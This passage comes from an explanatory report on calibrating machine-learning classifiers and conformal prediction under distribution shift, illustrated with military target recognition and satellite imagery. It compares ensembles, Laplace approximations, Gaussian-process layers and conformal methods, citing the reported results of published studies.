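where C measures the curvature, I is the identity matrix and λ is the prior precision, a number that limits how far weights can stray when the data don't constrain them. For a single weight with curvature 99 and λ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.1. With zero curvature it is 1, and λ alone determines it. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that developers can select λ on a validation set. That set comes from the old data too, so the choice that matters most for unfamiliar inputs rests on familiar ones.

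Sampling weights from this bell curve can produce networks that no longer fit even the training data. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes the usual fix, which treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near the trained values. Many developers apply the method only to the last layer, which takes little computation and requires no retraining, but this treats everything the earlier layers learned as certain. If those layers never learned to tell a decoy from a launcher, the last layer's uncertainty will not reflect that.

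**Gaussian-process output layers** use a statistical model whose uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training examples. SNGP, the best-known design, replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process and constrains the earlier layers so that very different images do not get similar internal descriptions. For each image, the new layer produces an expected lead m for one label over the other and a variance v for that lead. A standard approximation for two labels divides the lead by √(1 + πv/8) before converting it to a probability. A lead of 4 then gives 98% when v is zero, 88% when v is 8 and 65% when v is 100. The divisor acts as a separate temperature for each image, and its quality depends on whether the network's internal distances correspond to differences that matter.

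Gillis and Trappenberg compare the resources these methods need with those a single network needs. The table shows this comparison for an ensemble of M networks and S dropout passes.

| Method | What it averages | Training cost | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Nothing | 1, plus a calibration set | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | Separately trained networks | M | M |
| Monte Carlo dropout | One network with random units off | 1 | S |
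| Last-layer Laplace | Plausible last-layer weights | 1, plus the curvature | About 1 |
| Gaussian-process output layer | Plausible scores | Slightly over 1 | About 1 |

An ensemble commonly has five networks. A data center can run all five on every satellite image, but a small drone with one processor may lack both the memory and the time. Monte Carlo dropout with 30 passes would be even slower.

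### Tests on corrupted data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Nado and colleagues at Google and DeepMind tested whether methods that calibrate a model on familiar data keep it calibrated when the data change, a question later studies took up. They tested the main methods on images, text and online advertising data. For two image collections, CIFAR-10 and the much larger ImageNet, they made 80 corrupted versions of each test set, using 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five intensities. The table gives the ECE for the median corrupted version and for the 75th percentile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

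| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, 75th percentile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Dropout in last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

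Temperature scaling helped with mild corruption and much less with severe corruption. The ensemble's advantage was greatest when corruption was most severe. To check whether the ensemble was better merely because it was bigger, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in a single network, but this did not improve its calibration. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five members, although adding more, up to 50, still helped a little. On CIFAR-10, last-layer dropout was no better than the unmodified network, which fits the objection that last-layer methods ignore possible errors in the rest of the network.

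The favored methods did less well on the other data. On the advertising data, where the researchers simulated change by scrambling categories, temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. The ensemble, at 0.100, was no better calibrated than a single network by this measure, although its Brier score was better. Another test mixed DNA from ten kinds of bacteria that the networks had been trained on with DNA from 60 that they hadn't. Even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. This may be the study's most relevant result for military use, because it combines high confidence with classes missing from the training data.

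*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) used a similar protocol to compare a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, first with clean images and then at the highest intensity of corruption. Under that corruption, it found the same order as the earlier test.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | ECE, corrupted |
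|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.032 | 54.7% | 0.308 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |

The deep ensemble's calibration error was under one point on clean images and roughly thirty times larger on corrupted ones. If the ensemble was overconfident at every level, its average confidence on the corrupted images was about 78%, while its accuracy was 57.5%. Under the same assumption, the single network, which was 56% accurate, had an average confidence of about 88%. An army that replaced the single network with the ensemble would get better-calibrated probabilities, but they would still be about 20 points too high, and it couldn't have predicted this from the test on clean images.

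BatchEnsemble aims to provide an ensemble using the resources of one network. All its members share one large weight matrix in each layer, and each member rescales the matrix's rows and columns with its own two short lists of numbers. Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members hardly differed. On corrupted images, their disagreement on a standard measure was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble. The researchers note that Wen and colleagues, who introduced BatchEnsemble and reported better results, used larger networks and trained them for much longer.

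Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, reached the opposite conclusion using tables and time series instead of images. BatchEnsemble estimated uncertainty about as well as a deep ensemble, with far fewer parameters. The two studies don't strictly conflict, because they used different data and different networks. Even in Blørstad and colleagues' results, BatchEnsemble's uncertainty rose less on unfamiliar data. When they tested models on extreme values excluded from the training data of the California dataset, the variance due to disagreement rose from 0.001 to 0.386 in the deep ensemble but only to 0.073 in BatchEnsemble.

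On the same dataset, a single network had the best calibration scores both before and after the shift. All the models had overstated their uncertainty on the unshifted data, and ensembling added more. Under shift, however, the single network's typical error was about 0.54, against 0.18 for the two ensembles. The square of that error, about 0.29, was far above the network's average predicted variance of 0.044. A few very large errors would explain how the network could score well and still have a large typical error, because the calibration scores counted how many true values fell inside the predicted intervals and ignored how far outside the others were. That distance would matter a great deal to a forecaster of casualties or ammunition use.

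### Natural shifts

Roschewitz and colleagues tested models only on shifts that occur in practice, because blur and noise added to photographs by software may be a poor guide to how a model will perform in a new country or with a new camera. Their eight tasks included recognizing animals in photographs from wildlife cameras at new locations, reading mammograms from a different scanner, and finding tumors in tissue stained by another laboratory. They trained 420 models and combined five training methods with ten ways of adjusting the probabilities afterward.

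For single models, the most effective step was to add images unrelated to the task to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, equal to about 10% of the set. This improved calibration under shift on every dataset, including the medical ones, whose images look nothing like the textures. With the added images, plain temperature scaling did at least as well as a method designed specifically for shifted data. After accounting for the added images, the researchers found no significant differences among the adjustment methods.

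A likely explanation is that pictures with no right label push the fitted temperature up, which lowers confidence on everything. That would also explain why, on several datasets, the models that were best calibrated after a shift were noticeably, and sometimes much, worse calibrated on familiar data. A developer who judged the methods only on the original test set would have rejected the ones that worked best after the shift. An army faces the same choice with less information, since it has to decide before a war how much calibration in exercises to give up for calibration in a theater it hasn't seen.

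Training methods made less difference. Label smoothing trains the network toward slightly less than full certainty, and entropy regularization penalizes very confident outputs. Without later adjustment, the two together gave the lowest ECE under shift of any training method on seven of the eight datasets, and halved it on two of them. After adjustment, no training method was consistently better than ordinary training. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports that its new training method had a lower ECE than most rivals at every intensity of image corruption, but the results of Roschewitz and colleagues suggest waiting for tests on natural shifts.

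Starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a very broad collection of images, helped more consistently. Classifiers fine-tuned from such models were substantially better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, whichever adjustment the researchers used. A further test indicated that the advantage came from the earlier training and not from the size of the networks. The benefit extended to medical images, which is encouraging for other specialized uses, but it may be smaller for radar images or rarely photographed equipment.

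Ensembles of fine-tuned models gave the best results overall. Roschewitz and colleagues built each ensemble from three models drawn at random from their pool, so the members often differed in design or foundation model. An army that fine-tunes one foundation model five times would get less variety. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) observes that members derived from one pretrained network can only reweight what that network encodes.

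### Are ensembles better calibrated than their members?

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether ensembles improve calibration. Ovadia and colleagues and Zamyatin and colleagues found ensembles clearly better calibrated than single networks on corrupted images, and Roschewitz and colleagues found the same under natural shifts, whichever adjustment they applied. But Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, showed that averaging members' predictions doesn't necessarily improve calibration and can worsen it, as it did when the members were trained with mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, proved that if every member is calibrated, their average is underconfident.

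Averaging explains most of the disagreement. An ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, because each member gives the ensemble's chosen label no more probability than it gives its own top label. The ensemble is also usually more accurate than its typical member. Lower confidence and higher accuracy improve calibration if the members are overconfident, but worsen it if they are already calibrated or underconfident, as they may be after mixup.

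Suppose three networks with independent errors each choose between two equally common labels and always assign 80% probability to their choice. Each is right 80% of the time on old data but only 60% of the time on new data.

| Members' votes | Average probability | Right on old data | Right on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 80% | 98% | 77% |
| Two against one | 60% | 80% | 60% |

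On the old data, the members are perfectly calibrated and the ensemble is badly underconfident. On the new data, the members are overconfident by 20 points and the ensemble is almost perfectly calibrated. This close match depends on the particular numbers, and if the members' accuracy had fallen to 50%, the ensemble would be overconfident too. In general, though, an ensemble's underconfidence on the old data offsets some of the overconfidence that appears when conditions get worse.

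This matters for a disagreement about when to recalibrate. Rahaman and Thiery recommend fitting the temperature after averaging, and report that this can halve the ECE when training data are scarce. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend adjusting each member first and leaving the average unadjusted. In the example, a correction fitted to the ensemble on old data would raise 80% to 98% and 60% to 80%. The corrected confidences would be perfectly calibrated on the old data but about 20 points too high on the new. Roschewitz and colleagues observed the same trade-off. Recalibrating after averaging gave better results on familiar data for most datasets, while recalibrating before averaging gave better results after a shift for all of them. They also found that adding irrelevant pictures to the calibration set, which helps single models, tended to harm ensembles. Averaging and the added pictures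 both lower confidence, and together they may lower it too much.

This depends on the ensemble's members making different mistakes. If the three networks in the example always made the same mistakes, they would agree, and the ensemble would assign 80% confidence to answers that were right 60% of the time, as a single network does. Camouflage that fools one network may well fool others trained on the same photographs.

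### Object detectors and familiarity

Most of these results concern classifiers, which receive one image and choose one label. A targeting system more often has to find objects in a wide scene, and ensembles are harder to use there because boxes from different networks must be matched when they refer to the same object. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, tested ensembles of detectors that locate cars, pedestrians and other objects around a self-driving vehicle. An ensemble of six camera-based detectors was less accurate and slightly worse calibrated than one uncorrected detector. The matching step tended to merge small objects that were close together. Vehicles parked nose to tail in a column could be merged in the same way.

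The researchers' own method keeps one detector and adjusts each confidence according to how familiar the object looks. The detector describes every candidate object by a list of 256 numbers. They fitted a second model to the descriptions of correctly detected training objects, so that it could estimate how common any new description would have been among them. For temperature scaling, the adjustment is

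T(object) = T × [1 + γ tanh(s·d)],

where d is the object's familiarity relative to the calibration set, s is a fitted sensitivity and γ limits the size of the correction. The limit prevents wild corrections, but it also means that confidence can't fall very far. With T = 2 and γ = 0.5, the temperature for the strangest possible object is 3, and a raw score of 4 still gives 79%. The researchers also built a version of isotonic regression that takes familiarity into account, and it did better.

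They tested it on clean data, on scenes with simulated snow, fog and similar damage, and on a detector trained and calibrated in Boston and then used in Singapore. For the camera-based detector, the table gives a version of ECE that compares confidence with the share of detections that match a real object.

| Correction | Clean | Damaged | Boston to Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.086 | 0.130 | 0.101 |
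| Isotonic regression for each class | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.051 |
| The same, with familiarity | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.036 |

Ordinary isotonic regression fitted only on clean data removed much of the error even on damaged scenes. The detector evidently erred in much the same direction as on clean data, so the old correction still applied. Familiarity added almost nothing on the damaged scenes but considerably more in Singapore. Roschewitz and colleagues tried an earlier method of this kind on their natural shifts. It brought large gains on mammograms, made some results on stained tissue worse and hardly affected several other datasets.

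A measure of familiarity can only lower a detector's confidence in objects that look unlike its training data, so it can't help with the armed trucks described earlier, which look like all the others.

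## Conformal prediction and its guarantee when data change

Unlike the methods described so far, which try to make a model's probabilities more accurate, conformal prediction guarantees how often its output will be correct. It outputs a set of labels instead of a single one, such as {launcher, fuel truck} for a vehicle. Over many vehicles, these sets contain the true label at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%. The guarantee holds for any model, however badly calibrated, but it assumes that new cases are statistically similar to the calibration set, and a new theater usually violates that assumption.

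### From scores to a set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, uses a trained model and a calibration set. For example, a user might have 99 labeled images in the calibration set and want 90% coverage.

1. Score each calibration image by how badly the model did on it. A common score is one minus the probability the model gave to the true label, so a launcher to which the model gave 80% for "launcher" scores 0.2.
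2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.75.
3. For a new vehicle, include every label whose score would be no higher than the cutoff, which here means every label with a probability of at least 25%.

If the model gives a new vehicle a 60% probability of being a launcher, 30% a fuel truck and 10% a bus, the set is {launcher, fuel truck}. When the model forecasts a number, such as next month's deaths in a war, the score can be the size of the error, and the interval is the forecast plus or minus the cutoff.

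With n calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the cutoff is the kth smallest calibration score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The "+ 1" counts the new case. If k is larger than n, no calibration score is high enough to be the cutoff, so the set has to include every label. The set can therefore exclude labels only if there are at least 9 calibration cases for a 90% guarantee, or at least 99 for a 99% guarantee.

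### Why the guarantee holds

The proof needs only exchangeability, the assumption that the calibration cases and the new case could be reordered without changing their joint probability. If the new vehicle's true label were known, its score could also be computed, making 100 scores in total. If these scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. It is among them exactly when it is below the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores. That value is the cutoff, so the set then contains the true label.

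The proof holds regardless of the model's quality. A worse model has a higher cutoff and larger prediction sets, but the same coverage.

The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets and over all new cases. An army has only one calibration set. If each set has 99 cases, long-run coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 86% or 94% would not be unusual. Averaging over all new cases can also hide failures on a rare class. If 5% of vehicles are launchers, the prediction sets could leave out the true label for every launcher and still reach 90% coverage, provided they included it for about 95% of the other vehicles.

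*Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), distinguishes this average coverage from coverage for each class or each kind of input. Developers can guarantee coverage for each class by computing a separate cutoff for each, if they have enough examples. For 90% coverage of launchers, they need at least nine examples of launchers. Separate cutoffs also remain valid under label shift, because it leaves the distribution of scores within each class unchanged. Exact coverage for every possible input is impossible when inputs vary continuously, as images practically do, but an army can still calibrate separately for forest and town if it has labeled images from both.

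Even when coverage is high within every class, a particular prediction set may be unlikely to contain the true class. Suppose the detector from the range and the road assigns the set {target} to each vehicle that triggers an alarm and {other} to the rest. These sets are right for 90% of targets and 95% of other vehicles. On the road, where one vehicle in a hundred is a target, overall coverage is 95%, but only 15% of the {target} sets are right. A commander who reads "95% coverage" as a 95% chance that a vehicle that triggered an alarm is a target would overstate that chance by 80 percentage points.

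### What a shift can cost

When new vehicles come from a different distribution, a new vehicle's score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. With the cutoff of 0.75 from the example above, a vehicle whose top label has a probability of 90% gets a set containing only that label. If every output in the Air Force test that Simpson described had been like this, sets with 90% nominal coverage would have contained the true label about a quarter of the time.

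Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, proved a limit on the loss. Let R(Z) be the list of all n + 1 scores, and R(Zⁱ) the same list computed after the new case has traded places with calibration case i. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − [1/(n + 1)] × Σ d(R(Z), R(Zⁱ)),

where the sum runs over the calibration cases and d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. If the data are exchangeable, trading places changes nothing and the sum is zero. If the cases are independent and the distribution of a single score has moved by a distance δ, each term is at most 2δ − δ². A distance of 0.02 then guarantees coverage of at least 86%, and a distance of 0.3 guarantees only 39%.

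These are worst cases, so the true loss may be much smaller. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) generally gets tighter limits by using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares only the share of scores below each possible cutoff.

The bound depends on the scores rather than the images themselves, so if the soil in a new theater has a different color but the model ignores soil, coverage stays the same. But computing a score requires the true label, so an army with only unlabeled images can't calculate the bound. The bound also doesn't show whether coverage will be too low or too high. If vehicles in the new theater are easier to recognize, coverage will be too high and the sets will be larger than necessary.

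A small drop in average coverage can hide complete failure on a new class. If 2% of vehicles are of a type the model has no label for, overall coverage may fall by only about two percentage points, but every prediction set for those vehicles is wrong, even one that lists every label the model has.

Barber and colleagues measured the loss of coverage in a test that resembles a move to a new theater. They simulated an election night when only the 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone had reported, and predicted the change in the Democratic vote in 1,957 counties elsewhere. Ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 74.3% of the results. Giving more weight to counties whose population had resembled the target county's four years earlier raised coverage to 82.0%, and also using those weights to fit the model raised it to 84.0%.

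Users of this method have to choose the weights without looking at the data they apply to. If the distribution has not changed, the weights do not lower the guaranteed coverage. For data that arrive over time, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with each new case. With a factor of 0.99, their bound still allows coverage to fall by 37 percentage points once 100 labeled cases have arrived after a sudden change, and by 5 points after 300. They note that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new distribution bears no resemblance to the old one.

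### Reweighting the old cases

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restored the full guarantee when inputs change but P(Y | X) doesn't. The method gives each calibration case and the new case an importance weight, the new-to-old frequency ratio described earlier. The new case's score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinitely high. The cutoff is the lowest score for which cases at or below it carry at least 90% of the total weight. If the new case carries more than 10%, no finite cutoff exists and the set includes every label.

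Uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb for it is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The table applies it to 500 calibration images when 90% of vehicles in the new theater are under trees.

| Calibration images under trees | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Weight share of a new vehicle under trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.8 | 305 | 0.4% |
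| 50 | 9 | 62 | 1.8% |
| 5 | 90 | 6 | 15.3% |

In the last row, the prediction set for every vehicle under trees contains every label. The army would need at least nine images of vehicles under trees before the method could exclude any label. If it has none, the weight can't be calculated because that would require dividing by zero. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that every kind of input in the new data could also have occurred in the old data, so its guarantee doesn't cover terrain, viewing angles or equipment missing from the calibration set.

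In practice nobody knows the weights. Tibshirani and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, which requires no labels for the new ones. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p). They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by NASA airfoils, artificially shifting two of the five input variables. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of cases before the shift and 82.2% after it. Weighting restored coverage to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones.

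Even with only five variables, far fewer than an image has, one of the two types of classifier the researchers tried sometimes gave a 100% probability that an input was new, which made the weight infinite. They therefore kept its probabilities between 1% and 99%. This prevents a numerical error, but the resulting weights are no longer the ones in the theorem. A classifier will separate photographs of desert from photographs of forest much more easily than it separated these five-variable inputs.

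The theorem also fails if P(Y | X) changes, as it does when civilian trucks start carrying weapons. A separate version for label shift weights cases by their labels. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits it to Podkopaev and Ramdas. The label-shift version needs the new base rates, which are difficult to estimate.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard weighting also assumes the new distribution is fixed in advance, independent of the data used to build the model. An army that sends its drones wherever the model has found targets violates this assumption, because the data used to build the model then affect the inputs it later receives. An enemy who studies the model may change those inputs deliberately. Other researchers have extended the method to some of these feedback effects.

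### Adjusting after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference doesn't need to know how the data have changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, designed it for cases that arrive one at a time, with the truth becoming known after each prediction. The method keeps a working error rate αₜ, uses it to choose the cutoff, and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

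where α is the target error rate, errₜ is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which tends to enlarge the next set, and each success raises it by 0.001. Nine successes cancel one miss.

Gibbs and Candès proved that after T outcomes the average error rate differs from its target by at most

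[max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ] ÷ (Tγ),

where α₁ is the starting rate. The proof is short. If the working rate falls below zero, the method includes every possible answer, so it can't miss and the rate has to rise again. For similar reasons the rate can't go far above one. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since every miss and every success moves it by a known amount, its total movement determines the number of misses.

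With a step size of 0.01 and a starting rate of 0.1, the bound is 91 percentage points after 100 labeled outcomes, which is too loose to rule anything out. It falls to 9.1 points after 1,000 outcomes and 0.9 points after 10,000.

The same algebra gives a much tighter limit on excess misses, the error that users fear most. The working rate starts at 0.1 and can't fall below −0.01, so misses can exceed their expected number by at most 0.11/0.01, or 11. In 1,000 outcomes, where 100 misses are expected, there can be at most 111, an error rate of 11.1%. The bound is looser for the opposite error, in which the method misses too seldom because its sets are larger than they need to be.

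| Step size | Bound after 1,000 outcomes | Most misses possible in 1,000 | Consecutive misses at the start before sets include everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 18.1 points | 121 | 23 |
| 0.01 | 9.1 points | 111 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 1.9 points | 103 | 3 |

A larger step gives a tighter bound but makes the sets erratic, since three bad results in a row are enough to make them useless for a while. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to test the method on daily stock-market volatility. They examined 12 stocks and displayed four on which a fixed error rate had clearly failed. Coverage under the fixed rate dropped during the 2008 financial crisis for one of these, the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The adaptive method's coverage, averaged over two-year windows, stayed within the range that chance would produce.

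Stock prices provide a true answer every trading day, but an army may never learn what many of its targets were. The method can't adjust its working rate without these outcomes. A long-run average is also a poor guide to a particular week. If a model became worthless in a new theater, the method would still bring the error rate close to 10%, because about nine in ten of its prediction sets would include every label and the rest would be wrong. Gibbs and Candès derived results for shorter periods in a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022). Their earlier result of this kind had assumed a known amount of shift, a particular statistical model of the data and no retraining, and they wrote that none of these assumptions could reasonably be expected to hold in practice.

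Even the long-run bound doesn't hold when new classes appear, because its proof requires that a set containing every label can't miss. A set containing every known label still misses a vehicle of an unknown type. If enough of these vehicles arrive, the working rate keeps falling and the misses continue.

### Moving a calibration set to a new sensor

An army that replaces a sensor may have thousands of labeled images from the old one but no labeled images from the new one for calibration. It can collect unlabeled pairs of images of the same scene by flying both sensors together. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) uses such pairs in three steps.

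1. Train a network on the pairs to translate old-sensor images into new-sensor images.
2. Translate the labeled calibration images, keep their labels, and calculate conformal scores with the classifier for the new sensor.
3. Correct for imperfect translation by comparing the classifier's confidence on translated images with its confidence on real ones.

Doula tested two corrections. The first finds how much harder real images look than translated ones at each confidence level, takes the largest gap, and adds an allowance for chance. It then lowers the permitted error rate by that total. If the user permits 10% errors and the total is 3 percentage points, the method calibrates for 7%. The second correction gives more weight to translated images that resemble real ones.

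The coverage guarantee for the first correction has three assumptions: paired images have the same true label; developers use separate data to train the translator, calibrate, and measure the gap; and the gap in confidence is at least as large as the gap in true-label scores, apart from a small slack. The third is doubtful. If the classifier were 90% confident on both the translated images and real images from the new sensor, but right much less often on the real ones, the measured gap would be near zero and the correction would do almost nothing.

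Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Doula proved that without labels from the new sensor, a method that guarantees coverage for any relation between images and labels must sometimes output sets whose average size is at least (1 − α) times the number of possible labels. Unlabeled images can't rule out that labels are assigned at random, regardless of the image. With ten equally likely labels, a set of m labels would then contain the right one with probability m/10, so 90% coverage would take nine labels.

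The tests used two collections of artificially corrupted photographs, a set of paired radar and optical satellite images, and indoor scenes recorded both in color and as depth maps. The table gives coverage and average set size for a 90% target. Its third column shows what calibration with labeled images from the new sensor would have achieved.

| Test | Possible labels | New-sensor labels | Translation only | With lower error rate | With weights |
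|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 100 | 89%, 37.6 | 89%, 37.2 | 92%, 44.4 | 89%, 37.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet, corrupted | 200 | 90%, 69.7 | 90%, 70.2 | 93%, 86.3 | 90%, 69.7 |
| Radar to optical | 4 | 89%, 1.0 | 90%, 1.0 | 99%, 2.5 | 90%, 1.0 |
| Color to depth | 19 | 90.2%, 2.7 | 87.5%, 2.6 | 91.8%, 3.6 | 89.5%, 2.8 |

Most of the improvement in coverage came from translation. Lowering the error rate corrected a small shortfall on the depth maps, but on the satellite images it more than doubled the size of sets that already had the right coverage. Doula also tested 328 combinations of dataset, corruption and translator, many with only partly trained translators. In 11 of them, translation alone gave coverage more than one percentage point below that of calibration with new-sensor labels. Lowering the error rate restored coverage in all 11, to about 98% on average, with sets 1.8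 times as large. Weighting restored coverage in eight, and in the other three the effective sample size was below half the nominal number.

The allowance for chance means the method needs many unlabeled images. With 10,000 real and 10,000 translated images, the allowance adds 2.7 points to the gap, and with 1,000 of each it adds 8.6. Below about 740 of each, the allowance alone exceeds the 10% error rate the method is meant to permit, even if the translation is perfect. Some of the reported gaps are hard to reconcile with this formula. For the same CIFAR-100 test, the paper gives 1.5 points in one place and 3.1 in another, and the smaller figure is less than the allowance alone. This doesn't affect the coverage figures, which Doula measured directly on labeled test images.

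The experiments also test a change of sensor without the other changes a war brings. The old and new images show the same kinds of scene with the same mix of classes, and the classifier had already been trained on images of the new kind. To use the method, the Air Force program would have needed a classifier trained on overhead views and many missiles photographed from the side and from above at the same time. Image pairs collected over a home training range would not show what the new sensor would record in another country.

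For large mismatches, Doula suggests collecting 50 to 100 labels from the new sensor. With 99 labels that are representative of the new theater, ordinary split conformal prediction regains its full guarantee, without a translator or an assumption about confidence. An army that can get those labels should probably try ordinary split conformal prediction first.

### What larger sets gain and lose

Most of these repairs protect coverage by making sets larger. A large set can be useful because it shows that the model can't narrow the answer to one label, and a set with every label amounts to abstention. A crew that gets {launcher, ambulance} knows to look again, whereas it might have accepted "launcher, 60%".

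Prediction sets grow steeply as the required coverage rises. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports set sizes on CIFAR-100, without any shift. With one common type of score, the average set had 3.2 labels at 90% coverage, 6.9 at 95%, 13.3 at 97.5% and 25.8 at 99%. Few analysts could use a list of 26 possible vehicles, and the list alone doesn't show which are likely. Showing the model's probabilities beside the set would help, but the guarantee doesn't apply to them.

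Large sets can also make the small ones less reliable. Suppose a method with exactly 90% coverage processes 1,000 vehicles, so about 100 of its sets omit the true label. If every vehicle is of a known type, the sets that contain every label are always correct, so all the misses are among the smaller sets.

| Sets with every label | Sets with one label | Single-label sets that are right |
|---|---|---|
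| 0 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 400 | 600 | 83% |
| 800 | 200 | 50% |

In the last row, a unit that acts only on single-label sets would be right half the time, even though overall coverage equals the stated level. The unit should therefore measure how often single-label sets are right, separately from overall coverage.

Prediction sets also do not necessarily grow when an image is unfamiliar. Most scores for classifiers are computed from the model's probabilities, so an overconfident model can produce a small set for a type of object that was not in its training data. Akhavan Attar and colleagues show two CIFAR-100 images that a network classified with 100% and 99.8% confidence. It classified the first correctly but ranked the second's true label 27th. A measure based on the overall level of the network's raw outputs, and not just the gaps between them, was 32.5 for the first image and 14.1 for the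 second.

The researchers used this measure to rescale the conformal scores, which enlarges the sets for images with low raw scores and shrinks the others. On CIFAR-100 at 99% coverage, the average set fell from 25.8 labels to 22.9. The usual guarantee for exchangeable data still holds after rescaling. For unfamiliar objects, the rescaled scores can produce a larger set as a warning, but that set isn't guaranteed to contain the right label.

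## Tests on military targets and overhead images

Most of the studies described so far used photographs of everyday objects. Satellite, aerial and radar images are closer to what a targeting system receives, but most published tests on them report only accuracy.

The Pentagon figures that Air Force Times cited for Maven, about 60% overall and under 30% in adverse conditions, also measure only accuracy, not calibration. If Maven's average confidence also drops from 60% to below 30% in bad weather, its probabilities may be well calibrated in both conditions. If its confidence stays at 60%, it is overconfident by more than 30 points in bad weather. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which errors it counts. A detector can report a tank that isn't there or miss one that is, but only the false report has a confidence score to check. To judge Maven's calibration, an outsider would need records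 that pair each detection's confidence with its outcome, separated by terrain and weather.

Research papers have the same gap. For *Beyond Accuracy*, Nils Lehmann and colleagues searched 152 papers on foundation models for satellite and aerial images and found none that reported an ECE, a Brier score or a reliability diagram. The word "calibration" appeared only in the sense of adjusting the sensor.

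### Satellite images under cloud, noise and blur

Lehmann and colleagues measured the calibration of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers describing it. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was an untrained baseline with random filters. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained only a small classifier on top of it, a common way to adapt such models. Of the nine datasets they used, four require one label per image, such as a type of land cover, and five require a label for every pixel, such as "building".

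They then degraded the test images with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five grades of severity. Cloud, for example, covered about 20% of the pixels at grade 1 and the whole image at grade 5. The table gives averages over the four datasets with one label per image, the only datasets on which the researchers tested cloud.

| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, satellite-trained | ECE, photograph-trained |
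|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, grade 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, grade 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Noise, grade 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Noise, grade 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Blur, grade 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Blur, grade 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Almost every encoder became overconfident, so adding ECE to accuracy roughly estimates their average confidence. Across all 16 encoders, this estimate was about 84% on clean images, 69% under grade-3 cloud and 65% under grade-5 cloud. From clean images to grade 5, confidence fell by about 20 points while accuracy fell by 69. Grade-5 cloud may hide so much of the ground that no analyst could label the image either. If so, low accuracy is unavoidable, and the fault is that confidence stays as high as 65%.

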